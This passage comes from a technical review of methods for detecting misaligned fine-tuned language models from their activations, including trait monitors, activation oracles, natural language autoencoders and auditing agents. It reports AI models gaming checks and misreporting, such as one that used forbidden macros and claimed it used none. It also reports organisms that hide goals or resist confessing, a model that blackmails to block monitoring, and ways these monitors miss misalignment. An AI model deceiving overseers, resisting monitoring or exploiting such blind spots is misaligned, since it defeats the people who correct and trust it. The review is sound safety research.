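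| Size of weight changes in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The team rebuilt the "evil" vector from Chen and colleagues' prompts, using 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses per model. It caught nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did, but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Using a random forest with the persona vector cut the false-positive rate to 8.4%, but the monitor then missed 14.7% of the dangerous checkpoints. A single direction can therefore contain much of the signal without giving a usable monitor.

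The main axis is the combination of the seven traits along which the final calibration models differed most. It accounts for 78.6% of the variation between them, and moving along it mostly means becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. Two Llama runs moved equally far along this axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the one trained on subtly wrong advice. The full set of traits did better than the main axis alone because the two runs had different profiles across the seven traits.

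The choice of traits matters too. Seven directions for qualities such as humour, formality and warmth missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

But the names of the traits shouldn't be taken too literally. The monitor made the same decisions when it used only the scores for honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, and with honesty alone it missed just 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. The traits that mattered most also differed from model to model. A change in the power-seeking score is therefore weak evidence that a model seeks power. The random forest uses the scores as coordinates to recognise a kind of training it has seen before.

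The main result also depends on the random forest. A linear formula using the same seven drift values missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones.

### What the monitor had to learn first

Unlike methods that only need a clean reference, trait-space monitoring needs misaligned versions of the model for calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated without the bad medical advice and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. In the main test, the calibration data included bad medical advice, and two of the three test datasets also consisted of bad advice.

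A wider experiment suggests that the examples don't have to cover the same subject as the test data. The team added the number sequences and a dataset of reckless sports stories to the calibration data, removed all three advice datasets, and tested on advice. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When the team also removed the sports stories, it missed 68.0%. With both the advice and the sports stories removed, three of the four models had almost no dangerous checkpoints left in the calibration data.

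The reported error rates are per checkpoint, and checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. All five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. The monitor flagged none of the 12 runs that stayed safe, but 12 is a small sample, and all of them used the number sequences. If misaligned models were rare, even a 2.0% false positive rate could mean that most flagged checkpoints were safe.

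The monitor did not usually give advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first fired before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. In 16 it first fired at the same checkpoint as the crossing, and in the other four it fired later. This is unsurprising, since the random forest learned to estimate the model's current misalignment rate. The monitor's main advantage over questioning the model is that each check needs no generated answers and no judge, so it takes fewer resources.

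### Harmless training on the same prompts

A monitor that reacted to any substantial fine-tuning would be little use to a developer who fine-tunes models often. To test whether theirs did, Nghiem and colleagues took the dataset of reckless sports stories and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They trained each of the four models on 1,000 of the reckless stories and, separately, on the 1,000 safe stories for the same prompts. With three runs per model on each set of stories, this gave 24 runs, none of which were used for calibration.

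The reckless stories produced average misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, depending on the model. The safe stories never produced more than 0.5%. Both kinds of training moved the models in broadly the same direction. In Llama, the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, so the amount of drift would have been a poor guide to misalignment. But the monitor's predicted misalignment rate for the safe versions of Llama was only 21% of its prediction for the reckless versions. In Qwen, the safe stories caused 65% as much drift, and the predicted rate was 39% as high.

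Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. All the missed checkpoints, in Qwen and elsewhere, had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, so they had only just met the team's definition of dangerous.

This is better evidence than the number sequences gave that harmless training doesn't necessarily set off the alarm, because the two versions of each run had the same prompts and training settings and differed only in the stories. But it covers only one subject, and safe sports stories are a small part of what developers train on.

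### When the monitor needs recalibrating

Nghiem and colleagues also applied the calibrated monitor to models and training methods it was not built for. The table shows how many dangerous checkpoints it missed and what happened after they adjusted it.

| What changed | Missed at first | Missed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4 | 0% | No adjustment needed |
| A 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 16.4%, after calibrating on that model |
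| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 8.9%, with a lower threshold |
| Paraphrased prompts for building the directions | 8.8% | 4.6%, with a lower threshold |
| A starting model that was already misaligned | 100% | No reliable setting found |

Under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the drift reached its final size within ten training steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and the monitor underestimated how misaligned the models had become. It still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.931. Paraphrasing the prompts also barely changed the AUROC. In both cases, the errors came more from the threshold than from the directions. The figures with adjusted thresholds are optimistic, though, because the team chose the new thresholds using the correct answers for the test models.

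Over a long run of 626 steps, even harmless instruction data moved models far along the main axis, and an alarm based only on this distance wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The team replaced it with an alarm that uses the distance, the number of training steps and their ratio, and added a long harmless run to the calibration data. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice. On the harmless data, it flagged no checkpoints in three of the models and 2.8% in Gemma. However, it requires the number of training steps, which an outside screener might not know.

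The last failure in the table is the most serious for screening. The monitor measures change from the starting model, so if that model is already misaligned, there may be little change to detect. The original monitor flagged no checkpoints in these runs. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%. The best compromise was a threshold of about 22%, with "dangerous" redefined to mean a misalignment rate above 22%. At that threshold, the monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. Trait directions therefore depend on a clean reference model as much as simple activation differences do.

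### How little bad data leaves a trace

Activations can change well before behaviour does. An exploratory experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, with the bad share ranging from 5% to 100%. It compared each model's activations at one layer with those of a model trained only on good advice, using the cosine between them. At 5% bad data, the activations had moved 28% as far as they did at 100%, and at 10% they had moved 45% as far.

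Language models that judged the answers detected much less. On a general set of about 400 questions, they flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all the training data was bad. With prompts optimised to expose the problem, they did so when 50% of the data was bad, but below that they still flagged almost none.

The experiment measured the total change in direction, not movement along a trait's direction. Two models trained on slightly different sets of good advice would also differ somewhat, and without a measurement of that difference, it is hard to say how much of the 28% is due to the bad advice. It is also unclear whether a model trained on 5% bad data is dangerous in a way the questions didn't reveal, or has only learned some bad medical advice that it rarely uses.

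Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, reports detection at a still lower dose. CANARY subtracts the original model's activation from the suspect's and passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder. It removes features that mostly reflect writing style, and uses the squared length of what remains as the score:

S(x) = ‖filter(h_suspect(x) − h_original(x))‖².

In the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average score separated models trained with harmful medical advice from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000, even when only 1% of the training data was harmful. A method that amplifies the suspect model's differences from the original during text generation found no harmful output until 7.5% of the data was harmful. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens left the AUROC at about 0.5, so the score does not flag every kind of training.

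There are two reasons for caution. The prompts came from the same domain as the training data, and medical questions can elicit the bad medical advice a model has learned. The score also separated the models about equally well at every dose, with a gap between the average scores of 3.28 standard deviations at 1% harmful data and 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable dose assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the harmful share. If it doesn't, the score may reflect something about the contaminated runs other than the amount of harmful data.

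*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that internal methods such as persona vectors, trait-space monitoring and CANARY should complement behavioural tests, not replace them. It objects that none of these methods comes with a null test, which would show how large a score can be when nothing relevant has changed, or with a series of doses measured by behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues and Parekh both included harmless training runs, which come close to a null test, but neither experiment covers the range of harmless training that a screener would meet.

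### Whether misaligned models move the same way

A fixed direction can flag a new suspect model only if different kinds of harmful training shift models' activations in a similar way. It would also help if the direction already existed in the clean model, because the screener could then extract it without having seen the suspect model.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested both conditions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the clean model on the same response twice, first after instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after instructions that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code, and extracted four directions from each. These sets of directions overlapped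 by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random sets would score less than 0.001.

Nadaf then examined three models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They scored 0.90 on an index of how far their activations had shifted in a common direction, while matched random changes to the weights scored 0.11.

Interventions suggest that the shared directions help cause the misalignment. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout a harmful training run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the clean model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. This case is closer to screening, because a screener usually receives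 a model after training. Either the behaviour also depends on other directions by then, or removing the shared directions so late is less effective.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on the same three kinds of bad advice. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, which carry information between token positions, by how much each one pushed the activations towards a misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for every version.

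They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads with those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version. Outputs from the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between versions. The direction measurements used responses written by the medical version, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. The final tests used only nine prompts.

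The agreement between misaligned models is therefore strong, at least for bad advice. But a shared direction is useful for screening only if harmless models don't drift along it too. In Nghiem and colleagues' Llama and Gemma models, training on school mathematics moved the seven trait scores in almost exactly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though by a different distance. In Mistral and Qwen, the direction differed somewhat as well as the distance. So in some models, drifting in the shared direction shows only that the model received further training. To judge whether that training was harmful, a screener has to use the amount of drift or finer differences between the traits.

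The toxic persona feature rose in all of Wang and colleagues' emergently misaligned models, but other features depended on the training data. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, and those trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Models trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern. A screener could use the toxic persona feature alone because it rose in all of these models, but measuring several features might also reveal what kind of training a model had received.

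Nadaf's three models and Haseeb and Tahir's three are all Qwen models fine-tuned on bad advice with LoRA. Nghiem and colleagues tested more models, but they say their results don't cover deliberately hidden backdoors or models that recognise tests. A sleeper agent may not drift along these directions until its trigger appears, and a model that believes its harmful aims are right may not move towards anything it represents as dishonest or harmful.

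## Letting another model read the activations

The methods so far turn activations into word lists, vectors or scores, which the screener must interpret. Researchers can train a language model to do more of the interpretation by taking activations as input and replying in sentences. An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations, while a natural language autoencoder describes them without needing a question.

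### How an activation oracle learns to read

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model whose activations they want to read. They train it with LoRA on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 in which the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words just before or after it
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
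- 64,000 questions about an assistant's instructions, such as what tone they ask for

The researchers know the right answers because they have the original text in every case. None of the training activations comes from a fine-tuned model, so the oracle has to generalise to read a model organism's activations. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program scales the suspect's activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, then adds the two:

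h_new = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

If h = (2, −1, 2), with length 3, and v = (0, 3, 4), with length 5, scaling v to the length of h gives (0, 1.8, 2.4), and adding that to h gives (2, 0.8, 4.4). Because of the scaling, one oracle can read both single activations and differences between two models' activations. But the scaling also discards the size of a difference, so a tiny change from harmless training enters at the same strength as a large one, and the oracle will describe it just as readily.

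### One query about a suspect

One of Karvonen and colleagues' suspects is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on risky financial advice mixed with an equal amount of general chat. The query starts from a request for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, which has nothing to do with money:

1. Run the suspect and the original model on the request, and record both models' middle-layer activations at the first ten tokens.
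2. Subtract the original's activations from the suspect's.
3. Insert the ten differences into the oracle's prompt and ask, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"
4. Sample ten answers.
5. Give the answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which guesses what the fine-tuning data contained.

Both models receive the same request, so most of the effect of its details, such as the barista and the physicist, cancels out. The oracle's answers pointed to risky finance, even though the prompt was ordinary and the question to the oracle contained no hint of finance or misbehaviour.

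Across six suspects trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the agent's guesses earned an average grade of about 2 out of 5 on the scale that Minder and colleagues used for the Activation Difference Lens. The Activation Difference Lens scored about the same, and chatting with the models scored slightly lower. The oracle was easier to use because it needed no tuning for each suspect. In some runs the agent could also question both models, so not every grade is based on activations alone.

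On average, the oracle identified the subject but missed the harm, so it has the same weakness as the word lists. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that grades above 2 were possible, because only one of the six suspects had become broadly misaligned. But all six had learned to give bad advice, and an answer that named the subject and hinted that something was wrong would have earned a 3.

### What oracles recovered from fine-tuned models

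The best-known results come from models trained to keep a secret. In the word-guessing game Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The oracle also recovered hidden encoded instructions from models that follow them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that reads no activations, in which the researchers had the model complete a message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

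These tests did not use ordinary prompts. The Taboo prompt was "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The models refused to reveal the word, but the demand probably caused them to represent it in their activations.

A test with invented biographies is closer to screening. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then prompted them with only "My name is" and a name. The oracles for the open models correctly answered questions about that person's favourite food and other details about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time.

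The accuracy is low, but the biography test addresses an important objection. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Such an oracle would be useless on ordinary prompts, where the text shows no sign of misalignment. In the biography test, the text contains only a name, so a correct answer has to come from what fine-tuning added. The fine-tuned models also hadn't learned these facts reliably, scoring over 80% on open questions but only about 55% on yes-or-no versions, which may have limited what the oracle could find.

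The same paper proposes giving oracles activations from several layers and positions at once, inserting them more strongly, and training on text the model itself wrote. Reliability is the main thing to improve, because Karvonen and colleagues say their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

The wording of the question can also affect the oracle's answer. Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", to find out whether their organism took a prompt for a test. They then swapped the two options and averaged the results, in case the oracle tended to pick whichever came last.

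### Blind spots in oracles trained on the suspect

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on a suspect model's own activations read that model worse than other oracles did. They trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations.

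The effect was clearest in models that gave hints about the word and were trained only on the game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

The blind spot is in the oracle rather than in the model it reads. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

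The "leaf" oracle's activations still contained information about the missing word. A simple classifier applied to its late-layer activations identified which of the five words the suspect was hiding 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But when Bersia and Gaintseva read the same layer with the logit lens, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among possible next tokens, compared with 3 in the oracle trained on the original model. Removing the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability most. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout the training activations but was never the answer to a question. A screener should therefore train the oracle on the reference model, as Karvonen and colleagues do.

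Bersia and Gaintseva also took activations from unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?" They treat these prompts as a control, but this is the condition most relevant to screening. In the oracle trained on the original model, the median rank of the hidden word was between 1 and 3 when the suspect was giving a hint. On the unrelated prompts, the median rank was 1,411 for "book" and about 61,700 for "leaf", with the other three words in between.

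A classifier applied directly to the suspects' activations on the same unrelated prompts identified the hidden word over 98% of the time, so some trace of the training remained. However, the classifier was trained on other activations from the same 20 models, so it may have learned to recognise each model rather than its word. A screener with an unfamiliar suspect could not train such a classifier.

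### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make it from two copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

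L = E‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

They report the result as the share of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

share explained = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the share explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This brings the share explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor, which raises the share to 0.6–0.8 in the autoencoders evaluated.

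Working without a question helps when a screener does not know what to look for. It also removes a source of error, because an oracle can build a false answer around whatever the question mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording changed their own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a model's reply about electronic locks, it invented an explanation involving memorable brand names.

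NLAs also invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one autoencoder named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. However, they could check only claims about the text, and claims about what the model intends can't be checked that way.

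Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started some autoencoders from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, they rebuilt activations almost as well as autoencoders that started from sensible guesses, although 99.3% of their statements were still implausible. Even with a sensible start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. If larger models behave the same way, the verbaliser and reconstructor may be using words as a code that happens to look like English.

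### An audit of the model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of the organism that secretly caters to the biases of reward models. Its training documents describe a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 such biases.

They first read the start of the assistant's turn on nine prompts. Some asked about the secret ("What is your hidden goal?"), and others, such as a request for an omelette recipe, invited the behaviour. As training progressed, the descriptions mentioned reward-model biases more often, and some named the Oxford study. Neither kind of prompt is ordinary for this organism, so the test does not show whether the autoencoder would reveal the hidden aim on an arithmetic question, as the Jacobian lens did.

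They then gave the autoencoder to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also talk to the organism. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the organism had learned its odd habits exploited documented biases. In a typical successful run, the agent got the organism to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the autoencoder to the reply and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the organism's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them.

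The autoencoder's advantage had limits. It did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, many searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the organism produced descriptions of specific biases, but none that mentioned reward models.

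The verbaliser began as a copy of the organism, so it had already learned about the Oxford study before it read any activations. A description that names the study may therefore draw on the verbaliser's own memory as well as on the activation. Such a description is still a useful lead for an auditor, because the memory came from the organism, but it is weaker evidence of what the organism was representing in that activation. This verbaliser recovered the secret of the model it had trained on, whereas Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles lost it. The two experiments differ in both the training method and the kind of secret, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

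### How much internal tools help an auditing agent

AuditBench offers a broader comparison, with organisms that learned their behaviours from either example conversations or documents. To teach the organisms not to confess, Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated interrogator question a Claude model playing the fictitious PRISM-4. The interrogator sometimes supplied the opening words of a confession for the Claude model to continue. Whenever the Claude model revealed the behaviour, another model rewrote the reply without the admission.

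Half of the organisms learned to imitate the rewritten replies. The other half were trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also makes the original confessions less likely, and these organisms confessed less often. An error in the KTO data initially taught some organisms to write the user's next message as well as their own. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the error, retrained the affected organisms and reran the experiments. The figures below are from the corrected version.

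The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the organism, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of organism and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of unfinished texts for the organism to continue | 58.0% |
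| Batches of conversations in which the organism writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural test, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent reads the results. None of these tools uses the activations. The same three techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the improvement came from the number and variety of the prompts.

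The internal tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. They helped most with organisms trained on documents and taught by imitation not to confess, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With other organisms, they made little difference or lowered the rate by about four points. Oracles were one of the two best internal tools, beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours.

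Some tools had large effects on particular organisms that the averages don't show. One organism trained on documents is sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with sparse autoencoders and in 14 with an oracle. With either of two batch tools, it succeeded in 15. For organisms that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped, but having the organism write the user's messages did, because it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

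A readout can contain useful information even when the success rate is low. One organism writes code that works only for the specific cases in a test. The sparse autoencoder's readout included features for competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might learn more from the same tools.

In AuditBench, a readout adds less to an interactive audit than a good supply of prompts does. The oracle, sparse autoencoder and logit lens tools all read activations from a fixed set of 50 prompts, most of which probe for secrets, such as "What are you optimizing for that users don't know about?" The agent could also follow up any clue by trying to elicit the behaviour. The results therefore don't show what the readouts would reveal on ordinary prompts, which AuditBench was not designed to test.

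### Readouts in audits before release

By May 2026, Anthropic had used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents this as a way to find out what a model thinks but does not say during safety testing. In the published cases, the auditors already had a transcript of the model doing something odd and used the NLA to work out why.

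An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any Russian or the prompt gave any reason to expect it. The auditors therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

In another transcript, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 gave 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

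In the Mythos Preview case, which looked worse, the model used macros in a task that forbade them, then added a variable to claim it had used none. The descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the method to everyday use, as a control for measuring whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions indicated that the model thought it was in an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding assistant, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The method can therefore flag few transcripts of ordinary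 work, at least when the question is whether the model suspects a test. The control used a single model and did not look for implanted misalignment.

Each NLA description takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical for auditors to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A screen that reads one position on each of 10,000 ordinary prompts would need about five million tokens of description, which is feasible. Deciding which of those descriptions are accurate would be harder than generating them.

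## What a positive reading shows: intent, subject matter or leftovers of training

Suppose a screener asks a suspect model for a sorting function, reads its activations with the Jacobian lens and finds "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top of the list. None of these words appear in the list for a clean reference model. They may reflect an intent to cheat, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the activations of their coding organism as representing "deceptive intent". But the organism's training differed from the baseline's in several ways, and the new disposition is only one possible source of those words.

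### Four explanations

The table sets out four explanations of such a reading and what each one predicts.

| Explanation | Why the reading appears | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The model tends to cheat when it can | The reading rises and falls with the behaviour |
| Subject knowledge | The model has learned a lot about cheating | Documents that condemn cheating produce the same reading |
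| Constant bias | The training examples all shared a theme, so the model represents that theme on every text | The reading fades if the training data also includes unrelated text, even if the behaviour remains |
| Concentrated training | Training changed the model most on text like the training examples | Harmless training on similar text produces a similar reading |

A positive reading can have more than one cause in the same model. A model trained to cheat has usually also learned about cheating, often from thousands of very similar examples. The screener therefore needs to know how much of the reading would remain if the model had no disposition to cheat.

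### Removing the constant difference

The best evidence for constant bias comes from further experiments by Minder and colleagues on the average activation difference. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict those documents slightly better by always giving baking-related words a higher probability. The same bias should make its predictions worse on other text.

To test this, they ran both models on the same text. They replaced the part of the suspect's activation that lies along the average difference δ with the corresponding part of the reference's activation, and left the rest alone:

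h_new = h_suspect + [(h_reference − h_suspect) · d] d, where d = δ / ‖δ‖.

In the earlier example with three texts, δ was (0, 0, 2), so d is (0, 0, 1). On text A, the suspect's activation was (3, −1, 4) and the reference's was (2, −1, 2). The replacement gives (3, −1, 2). The third number now matches the reference's, but the first is still 3 where the reference has 2.

Minder and colleagues then measured how the replacement changed the loss, or average error in predicting the next token, of three small suspect models, each trained on documents about false facts. In all three, the loss on the training documents rose, so the constant difference had been helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the constant difference had been making their predictions worse there, as expected if these two models had overfit to their training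 documents.

The result for Gemma 3 1B was less clear, because the model's loss on web text rose slightly. Replacing almost any direction disrupted this model, probably because fine-tuning had moved its activations so far from the original's. For comparison, the team replaced differences between activations at random pairs of tokens, which had a noticeable effect in Gemma but almost none in the other two models.

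The experiment explains why training produces a constant difference. It doesn't show whether the implanted belief depends on that difference, because Minder and colleagues measured the models' predictions, not their statements about the false facts.

### Diluting the training data

If uniform data causes the bias, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 extra samples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, none of their agents averaged above 2 out of 5 when graded on how well they described the training.

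The traces may have weakened because the diluted models learned the false facts less well. This partly explains the result in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace disappeared after the first 4,000 samples and belief in the false facts also declined. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the traces weakened with a much smaller loss of belief.

They ran a similar comparison on models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, this time mixing general chat into the training data. The traces again became weaker, although agents that used them still earned better grades than agents that could ask the models 50 questions. The misalignment persisted; mixing reduced it slightly for some kinds of advice, but the kind of advice mattered far more.

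A developer can weaken the reading while leaving the behaviour mostly unchanged. Szablewski and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they adjusted the training of their model organisms so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to detect from the readouts in some of these models than in others. If readings measured only the disposition, models that behaved alike should have given more similar readings. The strength of a reading is therefore poor evidence of how strong the disposition is, and a model with a weak reading may still be unsafe.

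The bias that remains after mixing is harder to explain. It could come from the disposition or from a theme that still runs through much of the training data. Minder and colleagues also tried to prevent the bias by removing the average differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning, but a substantial bias still developed, perhaps because the models learned to represent the theme along other directions.

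Constant bias could also explain the more impressive of the two Jacobian lens results. In the model organism that caters to reward-model biases, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on an arithmetic question. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a standing representation of the hidden objective. But a model trained on a lot of text about reward-model biases might represent that theme on every prompt, whether or not it had adopted the objective. The baseline lacked the implanted objective, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the training text.

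### Deception words before any cheating

Constant bias explains the coding organism less well, because its deception words disappeared on prompts unrelated to code. Subject knowledge is a stronger alternative explanation here, since the words were already common after training on the synthetic documents alone. Documents about ways to cheat discuss tricks and fakes, and a coding request might activate what the model learned from them.

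The later checkpoints somewhat support the disposition explanation, because the word counts rose and fell with the behaviour. However, reinforcement learning also focused training on coding tasks, which could have strengthened any association the documents created between code and cheating. The results from these four checkpoints don't distinguish between the two explanations.

It would help to know how the model behaved after training on the documents alone, but accounts differ. Golechha, Black and Bloom say in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built the organism, found no rise in misalignment at that stage. Jose and Stastny say that avoiding such a rise required a particular set of documents and a training mix in which only 1% of the documents described cheating.

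Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the procedure on four open models with about 70,000 documents. The models learned how the cheats worked but were mostly no more likely to use them unless the instructions mildly encouraged it. The documents did raise the overall misalignment score of the two larger models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. During later reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. Training on the documents therefore did not determine whether a model would cheat, even when reinforcement learning rewarded it.

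Jose and Stastny's documents presented cheating as acceptable, but they also affected behaviour before any reinforcement learning. The trained model did worse on one test, in which it could use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a system that reads its internals for signs of misalignment. It did no worse on the other tests. During reinforcement learning, it learned to cheat faster than a model that had not been trained on the documents, and nearly every run was cheating within 15 steps.

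This complicates the distinction between knowledge and disposition, because documents can create a weak disposition or make a strong one easier to learn later. The deception words might therefore be a useful warning about what further training would do, even if the model would not yet cheat. Testing whether it would cheat requires giving that checkpoint tasks on which it can cheat and counting how often it does.

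### A pilot study of concealment

A small pilot experiment suggests that what looks like an attitude in a lens reading can easily be just the subject matter. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model that tends to give officially acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions about China. The experimenter wrote 95 sensitive questions and paired each with a harmless one of the same form. One pair, for example, asked whether Taiwan is a sovereign country and whether Iceland is. The score measured how strongly the Jacobian lens showed a word connected with the statement the model had avoided.

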